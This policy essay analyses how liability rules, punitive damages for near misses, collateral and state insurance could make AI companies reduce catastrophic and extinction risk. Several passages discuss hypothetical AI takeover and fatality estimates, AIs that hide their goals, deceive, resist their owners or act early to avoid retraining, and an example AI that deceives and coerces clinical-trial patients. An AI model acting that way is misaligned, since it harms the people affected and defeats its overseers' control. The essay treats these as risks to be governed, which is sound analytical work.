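Owners may also disagree with the public about who would pay. Trout lists "charity hazard," taking less care because the government might pay for the damage. If owners expect a bailout to cover everything above $100 billion, their expected loss from a 5% chance of a bounded catastrophe is $5 billion with or without limited liability. Removing limited liability would then not change their decisions unless the government could convince them that it wouldn't bail them out.

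### Outcomes that are neither bounded nor extinction

AI might take over the world and leave many people alive. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt calls the topic very speculative, but guesses that if AI systems acting against their developers' intentions seized practically all power, humans would go extinct about 25% of the time. He guesses that about half of the people now alive would die on average. AIs that cared about humans even slightly might spare them, because keeping them alive would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month. But killing large numbers of people might help the AIs take or keep power.

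John Clark Levin thinks a takeover would probably kill either relatively few people or everyone. He argues that people would fight back, so they are unlikely to die as a side effect of rapid industrial growth. Whether he is right greatly affects how many people would live, but it matters little for limited liability, because survivors of a takeover probably couldn't collect damages.

Sorting catastrophes by whether anyone survives can therefore give the wrong answer. Suppose there is an 8% chance of an AI takeover, and a separate 5% chance of a bounded catastrophe after which courts still work. If a quarter of takeovers lead to extinction, the chance of extinction is 2% and the chance of a takeover with survivors is 6%. Someone who counted takeovers with survivors as bounded catastrophes would conclude that removing limited liability raises the owners' expected loss by 58%, from $95 billion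 to $150 billion.

But nobody could collect damages after the takeover. Suppose the owners survived it but lost their $1 trillion of wealth. Removing limited liability would then raise their expected loss from $125 billion to $150 billion, an increase of only 20%. Both calculations use the same estimates of danger and differ only in whether they assume courts would work after a takeover.

The 2023 survey's combination of extinction with permanent disempowerment is less of a problem than it first seems, because limited liability would matter little in either case. The combined figure still overstates what owners would lose, since some of them might live comfortably under AI rule. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, seems to have both outcomes in mind when he sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic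 researcher’s human extinction warning*).

A takeover with survivors could also be almost as bad for future generations as extinction. Greenblatt expects that it would probably make the future much less good. Someone who gives future people a lot of weight should therefore include such takeovers in the expected harm that company law can't address.

Other outcomes are harder to classify. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project with 11 forecasters worried about AI and 11 skeptics. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%. The project also considered declines in population and very low self-reported well-being. Courts might survive either, but as with a loss of control, it's hard to see what damages they would award for widespread misery.

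A seizure of power by a company's leaders fits the model worst, because they would gain from it. In the mostly bounded case, suppose the leaders own the company and, like the founder in the previous section, see a 1% chance of absolute power worth $1 trillion to them. That expected gain of $10 billion reduces their expected loss to $35 billion with limited liability and $60 billion without it. Removing limited liability now raises their expected loss by 71%, up from 56%, but they expect to lose less than before in both cases.

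## Can liability for smaller disasters lower the risk of extinction?

A single precaution can reduce the risk of both a smaller disaster and extinction. A company that stops its AI from acting on the internet unsupervised makes it harder for the AI to commit fraud, and harder for a more dangerous system to collect money and computers. If owners take such precautions because they might have to pay for the fraud, everyone also gets some protection from extinction. Limited liability could therefore affect the risk of extinction by changing how much owners care about the smaller disaster.

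In the mostly bounded case from the previous section, there is a 5% chance of a $5 trillion disaster and a 1% chance of extinction. Suppose a $40 billion safety program would eliminate the risk of the disaster and halve the risk of extinction. With limited liability, the program would save the owners $25 billion in expected losses from the disaster and $10 billion from the lower chance of dying. That total of $35 billion is less than the program's cost, so they don't pay for it. Without limited liability, the expected savings from avoiding the disaster double to $50 billion, which brings the total to $60 billion, so they do pay. Limited liability therefore adds half a percentage point to the risk of extinction, even though extinction would cost the owners the same amount under either rule.

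The example assumes that one program works against both dangers. A filter that blocks questions about designing viruses might prevent a terrorist attack, but it would do little about an AI that hides its goals. How much the precautions overlap depends on how AI systems fail, and there is little evidence on that.

### Charging for near misses

A near miss, or warning shot, is a limited harm that shows a much worse one could have happened. *Foom Liability*, by the economist Robin Hanson, proposes making AI owners pay extra for near misses. In a "foom" scenario, an AI improves itself very quickly, its values change along the way, and its owners notice nothing until it can resist them. It then kills everyone. Hanson expects many near misses for every complete disaster, because so many things have to go wrong for the disaster to happen. An AI that tries to hide its plans and fails would be one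 such near miss. If owners owed more for closer misses, their efforts to avoid paying would also make the worst case less likely.

Hanson would make owners strictly liable, require them to carry insurance, and set damages at

D = (M + H) · F^n

where H is the harm to the victims, M and F are numbers that lawmakers choose (M above 0 and F above 1), and n is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm. The AI might have been improving itself, acting as an agent, working on a wide range of tasks, deceiving people on purpose, changing its values greatly, fighting its owners for control or stealing other people's property. The eighth condition is that its owners monitored it negligently.

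Suppose the victims lose $9 million and M is $1 million. With F at 2, the owner owes $10 million if no condition applies and $2.56 billion if all eight do. With F at 10, the owner owes $1 quadrillion if all eight apply. Nobody has to estimate the chance of extinction to calculate these amounts, but they depend heavily on the choice of F.

Hanson wanted a fixed formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil told Filan that it wouldn't limit them much, because many of its eight conditions are matters of degree. He also sees no good reason to weight all eight equally.

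### Weil's formula

Weil would instead base the extra charge on the harm that the company risked. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. Since no court could collect for those afterwards, he would use punitive damages in smaller accidents to charge companies for their expected cost.

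His main example is an AI that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. A few hundred of them become ill and sue. The company presumably believed the system was safe, but it couldn't have been sure a failure would be this limited.

Suppose that when the company released the system, it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of killing all 8.2 billion people. The first risk comes to 100 expected deaths and the second to 8,200. At $10 million a life, the total expected harm is $83 billion, and extinction accounts for about 99% of it.

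*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a post by Weil, gives a formula for dividing this sum among the people who sue:

S = N · (CP / CT) · (EP / EA)

- S is the punitive damages one plaintiff receives.
- N is the expected harm that no court could collect for, here $83 billion.
- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, the money that makes up for the injury itself.
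- CT is all the compensable harm that the company's decision could have been expected to cause.
- EP is the elasticity of the uncollectable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury. If precautions that halve this kind of injury also halve the uncollectable risk, it is 1. If they reduce the risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.
- EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable injuries.

Suppose the same system was certain to do $60 million of harm to trial patients and $40 million through billing errors. Preventing the deception would also do a lot to prevent a catastrophe, so its elasticity is 1, while preventing the billing errors would do little, so their elasticity is 0.1. The average elasticity, weighted by harm, is 0.64. The patients then receive $77.8 billion in punitive damages and the victims of the billing errors receive $5.2 billion, for a total of $83 billion.

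A charge of this size could change a company's decision. In another of Weil's examples, a company has a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a 1 in a million chance of destroying the world. The gamble is worth $50 billion on average to the company, but the expected deaths cost $82 billion, so the company would refuse the gamble if it expected to pay that cost.

US courts couldn't easily adopt the formula. They award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and have never based them on harm that didn't happen. The Constitution also limits the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, and the ratio in this example is 830 to 1. Weil doesn't expect courts to make such a large change and thinks legislation is more likely. The Future of Life Institute's model bill wouldn't be enough, because it makes developers strictly liable only for catastrophic harm that has occurred. A trial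 that made a few hundred people ill might not reach the bill's threshold of 500 serious injuries.

### The liability cap returns

No company can pay more in punitive damages than it has. If a near miss is certain, a company worth $0.5 trillion can pay the full charge only if the risk of extinction is at most about six in a million, because six millionths of $82 quadrillion is roughly $0.5 trillion.

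The limit is lower if near misses are rare. If only one dangerous release in ten leads to a near miss, the charge has to be ten times as large for the company to expect to pay N on average. Weil's formula does this, because CT is the expected harm, and a 10% chance of a near miss makes it a tenth as large as the harm a near miss does. But Weil also writes in his post that CT can be estimated just by measuring the harm the system has actually done. A court that followed this advice would charge a tenth of the right amount.

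The table shows the highest risk of extinction for which the company could pay in full. The last column is for the case where victims could collect another $0.5 trillion from the company's owners.

| Chance of a near miss | With limited liability | Without limited liability |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 in a million | 12 in a million |
| 10% | 0.6 in a million | 1.2 in a million |
| 1% | 0.06 in a million | 0.12 in a million |

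Valuing a life at $100,000 instead of $10 million would multiply every figure by a hundred. Counting another 100 billion future people would divide every figure by about thirteen.

These limits apply to one system, while most forecasts cover the whole industry. The superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. Spread evenly over 1,000 systems, that is 3.8 in a million per system, a risk the company could pay for if a near miss were certain. The tournament's AI experts put the chance at 3%, or 30 in a million per system, which the company couldn't pay for even then.

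An article in Noema argues for punitive damages because a company already facing bankruptcy has no financial reason to avoid doing more harm. A punitive award that the company can't pay has the same weakness. Suppose the risk of extinction is one in a thousand, the chance of a near miss is 10%, and the company is worth $0.5 trillion. The full award after a near miss would be $820 trillion, which would bankrupt the company, so its expected loss is 10% of $0.5 trillion, or $50 billion. Halving the risk of extinction wouldn't change that expected loss, because the company still couldn't pay the award.

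Even a charge far below the full amount can be useful. A company that expects to lose $50 billion from near misses has good reason to spend $20 billion on a program that prevents them, and if the program also halves the risk of extinction, the public gets that benefit too. Removing limited liability would double the expected loss to $100 billion and make more such programs worth buying. How much this lowers the risk of extinction depends on how far precautions against near misses also prevent extinction.

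As with the chemical plant's valve, a negligence rule might give a better incentive above the liability cap. Strict liability gives the company no reason to pay $20 billion for a program that halves the risk of extinction but doesn't prevent near misses. But under a negligence rule, the company would save the whole $50 billion if the program would persuade a court that the company had been careful. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan 2026) favors negligence partly for this reason.

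Weil replies that nobody yet knows how to make these systems safe, so a plaintiff would struggle to name a precaution the company should have taken. He also thinks courts in negligence cases rarely consider whether the company should have built the system at all. Ramakrishnan disagrees and cites a 2014 Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Judges could treat an AI model the same way, though they would be ruling on a danger that experts dispute.

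### What if there is no near miss?

Some paths to extinction might give no warning. An AI clever enough to kill everyone might also be clever enough to wait until it was likely to succeed. Weil (2024) accepts in *The limits of liability* that his proposal wouldn't work for dangers that are unlikely to produce near misses.

He offers several reasons to expect some warning. A system might aim only to finish a task, whether or not people caught it afterwards. It might attempt a takeover too early, perhaps to act before retraining changed its goals. Even if one system gave no warning, a slightly different one might. The proposal can also work without a near miss ever happening, since companies will take care if they expect to pay for one.

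That expectation would have to exist before the first accident. Courts can't announce in advance how they will rule, and a lawsuit can take years. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil therefore argues for legislation, especially if AI might improve too quickly for courts to decide early cases in time.

He would also require insurance, so that a company whose leaders see no danger would still have to convince an insurer. But insurers cover at most $10 billion to $20 billion for one company, and the charge in his example is $83 billion. A follow-up to Hanson's post, also called *Foom Liability*, proposes requiring the most ambitious AI companies to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Even the lower figure is close to what insurers now offer.

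Companies might also learn to prevent near misses without making extinction less likely. Weil worries about this and designed the formula to discourage it. If a company halves the chance of a near miss but leaves N unchanged, the charge for each near miss doubles, so the company expects to pay the same total unless it eliminates near misses completely.

This protection works only for companies that can pay. The company in the earlier example has a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction and a 10% chance of a near miss. If it halves the chance of a near miss, its expected loss falls from $50 billion to $25 billion, because it can't pay any more when the charge rises. So the most dangerous companies would have the strongest reason to suppress warnings instead of reducing the danger. Removing limited liability would help only if it raised the cap above the full charge.

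A company can also avoid learning about the danger. Weil suggests estimating N by testing whether a system could cause particular kinds of catastrophe and how likely it would be to try. The results could cost the company billions of dollars in court, so it might prefer not to run the tests. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious flaw in liability in general, because the public depends on AI companies to discover what their systems can do.

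He suggests several remedies for legislatures to consider. Companies that fail to investigate and disclose their accidents could owe extra damages. If a company that hired no independent evaluators caused a catastrophe, its officers and directors could be personally liable, so victims could collect from their wealth as well as the company's. But he doubts these changes would be enough. In 2024, he called tort law the best way to regulate AI, but he now wants the law to require companies to investigate and reduce their risks, with independent parties checking their work.

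A charge that a company can't pay could even make it more reckless. Suppose a company with $500 billion expects to owe $600 billion when a trial ends. Before then, it could spend $200 billion on a rushed project with a 10% chance of bringing in $1 trillion. The project loses $100 billion on average, so a healthy company would refuse it. But this company's shares will be worthless if it does nothing. If the project succeeds, the company can pay its victims and its shareholders keep $700 billion, so a 10% chance of success is worth $70 billion to them.

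Finance theorists call this gambling for resurrection, and Ramakrishnan fears that an AI company in trouble might do it by racing even faster. Limited liability makes the gamble attractive because the victims lose the $0.2 trillion if the project fails. Shareholders would refuse the gamble if they had to cover the shortfall themselves and had enough wealth to do so. If the project could also kill everyone, shareholders with limited liability would still have their lives and other wealth to lose. If these were worth $1.5 trillion, as in the previous section's example after excluding the company's shares, shareholders would accept an extinction risk of up to about 4.5%.

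### Can a jury estimate the risk of extinction?

The charge depends heavily on a probability that nobody can check. If a jury decides that the risk of extinction was one in ten million, the company in Weil's example owes about $8 billion for it. If the jury decides it was one in 100,000, the company owes $820 billion and goes bankrupt. AI experts often disagree about the risk by more than a factor of 100.

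Juries may also overestimate a danger after seeing an accident. Reid Hastie and W. Kip Viscusi attribute poor decisions about punitive damages to this hindsight bias, but Lempert disputes their research in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*. Weil proposes asking what risk a reasonable person would have estimated when the company released the system. Evaluators could use the accident to decide which kinds of catastrophe to study, but not to raise their estimates of how likely those were.

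Weil also argues that juries don't need to be precise, because if some awards are too high and others too low, companies will still expect to pay about the right amount. But the errors don't cancel when some awards exceed the liability cap. Suppose the correct charge is $0.4 trillion, and juries are equally likely to award $0.1 trillion or $0.7 trillion. A company with $0.5 trillion would pay either $0.1 trillion or $0.5 trillion. Its average payment would be $0.3 trillion, a quarter less than the correct charge, even though the average award is correct.

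His best reply is that regulators face a harder problem, because they have to know both how large the danger is and what companies should do about it. A court that charges for risk can leave the second question to the company. This is a good argument where companies understand their own systems better than the government does, but it doesn't solve the problem of how the court would estimate the danger.

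### Collateral instead of damages

Collecting money before a disaster avoids some of these problems. In Tan's proposal, the company or country that deploys AGI first would have to put up money through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. It would get the money back once the system proved safe. If it deployed without an independent safety certificate, it would lose the money even if nothing went wrong.

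Tan's equation describes a different rule. In the notation of his race model, with C for the collateral, the leader's payoff becomes

(1 − k) · (1 − p) · V − p · (D + C) − I

Here the leader loses C only if the AI turns out to be unsafe, which has probability p. The follower doesn't lose C, so the term no longer cancels when the players compare leading with following. Tan derives from this that collateral of 2D would make the leader wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two players combined.

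But if the unsafe AI kills everyone, the leader has no use for the money. Under the equation, the leader loses the collateral only in that outcome, where the loss may not matter, and gets it back otherwise, when money is still useful. The table compares the possibilities using the earlier numbers (I = 1, D = 100, a 10% chance of ruin and no prize for second place) and collateral of 22.2.

| Rule | Value of AGI above which a player would rather lead |
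|---|---|
| No collateral | 1.1 |
| Loses it only if the AI is unsafe, and money keeps its value | 3.6 |
| Loses it only if the AI is unsafe, and everyone dies | 1.1 |
| Loses it for deploying without a certificate, and misses it only if still alive | 23.3 |

The arrangement in the last row reaches the threshold that is best for both players with about a ninth of the collateral that Tan's equation requires. The proposal he describes therefore works better than his model of it.

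Tan admits that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of global ruin, and expects collateral to work best against disasters that leave survivors. He thinks smaller amounts would still help prevent extinction, because a developer can't tell in advance whether an unsafe system would cause a survivable disaster or extinction. This argument assumes that both have the same causes, which is the same uncertain assumption behind Hanson's and Weil's proposals.

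Tan doesn't mention that, to deter a company from skipping certification, collateral only has to exceed what the company would gain by skipping it. In the first section's example, skipping a round of safety work had an expected gain of $20 billion. If skipping it meant a certain loss of $25 billion in collateral, the company would do the work, even if the risk of extinction were 1% and the expected harm $820 trillion. A leading AI company could afford to post $25 billion. The liability cap would become a problem only if the gain from deploying early exceeded what the company could post.

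Tan concedes that a leader near the end of a race might willingly give up its collateral in return for total dominance, so he also proposes sharing the prize. With the same numbers, guaranteeing the follower 48% of AGI's value would raise the threshold to 23.3 without any collateral. Both measures need someone to enforce them, which is a problem if the players are the United States and China. Collateral also depends on the quality of the certificate, since a company whose dangerous system passes the test keeps its collateral.

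### A state insurer

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, would charge companies for the risk of disaster before they train a system. He doubts that courts could find enough accidents related to the worst risks, and expects that they would improvise their estimates of the connection. Companies might then invest in good lawyers rather than safety research. Under his plan, the government would insure developers against disasters too large for private insurers, and anyone training a model above a certain size would have to join and pay a fee for each training run.

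If a company has to pay a fee before training a system, it can't train one it can't pay for. Under Weil's proposal, it could train the system anyway and go bankrupt after a near miss. If the fee for a 1 in a million chance of extinction is $82 billion, the fee for a 1% chance would be $820 trillion, which amounts to a ban. Limited liability doesn't affect the fee, because the company pays it before any disaster, when there is no debt for its shareholders to escape.

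The government would set the fee by surveying experts, including the developers themselves. To encourage honest answers, it would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert gives an answer and also predicts how others will answer. Experts earn a reward if their answer is more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30% of experts say that the risk is above one in a million, but the group predicted 20%, those who gave that answer are rewarded. An expert who expects most of the others to be honest can expect the largest reward from answering honestly too.

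Developers would still want to report low risks to reduce their own fees. Trout's main remedies are to make the rewards very large or to leave a developer's answers out of the calculation of its own fee. He would also fine developers that colluded and reward whistleblowers. He would bar participants from surveying experts just before the official survey, because the method works only if participants predict the other answers from their own knowledge. This condition may be hard to meet, since several organizations already publish experts' estimates of AI risk. Even experts who answer honestly can all be wrong about something that has never happened.

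Trout criticizes the fees for government insurance of US nuclear plants because they depended only on a plant's maximum power, so they gave operators no reason to take other precautions. His own fee could have a similar flaw, since he recommends basing it on computing power, adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. Unless the survey also asks about each developer's precautions, a careful company would pay as much as a careless one of the same size.

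Part of the money would go back into safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more to projects with many contributors. Under the standard formula, if four companies each gave $1 million to a project, the government would bring the total to $16 million, but it would add nothing if a single company gave $4 million. This would help with a problem that liability doesn't solve: a company has less incentive to fund safety research because its discoveries also benefit its rivals.

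Trout acknowledges that the government couldn't pay claims after an extinction either, so the fee for that risk is a tax. Weil objects to such taxes because two AI systems of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. A carbon tax is easy to apply because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. Weil would rather wait for an accident that reveals more about a system, but some dangerous systems may never have a small accident first.

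### Would a near miss slow the race?

Tan disagrees with the many people who expect a serious accident to frighten AI companies and governments into slowing down. In his model, an accident that convinces both players that extinction would be worse than they thought only raises D. The increase cancels out, unless a player thinks its own system is the safer one, in which case it gives that player more reason to deploy first.

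An accident could change more than D. If it convinced both players that the chance of ruin was 50% instead of 10%, the threshold for deploying would rise from 1.1 to 2. If it also led each player to see a 20% chance that the other would hold back, D would no longer cancel out, and fear of extinction would start to restrain them. Tan makes an exception for an accident severe enough to bring in new liability rules or prize-sharing. So his claim holds best for an accident that changes neither player's expectations about the other and leads to no new laws.

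Only the developer responsible for a near miss pays damages for it, but if they bankrupt the leading developer, a less careful rival may take its place. Developers could also move to countries with weaker rules, and a court can't easily collect from a foreign company that has few assets in the country where the injury happened. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is far more worried about foom than Hanson is, thought Hanson's plan might help if it applied worldwide.

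Governments that build AI themselves would be even harder to influence. The law often protects them from lawsuits, and Weil points out that officials respond more to political pressure than to the prospect of damages. If governments took over the leading AI companies, near-miss charges would lose most of their effect.
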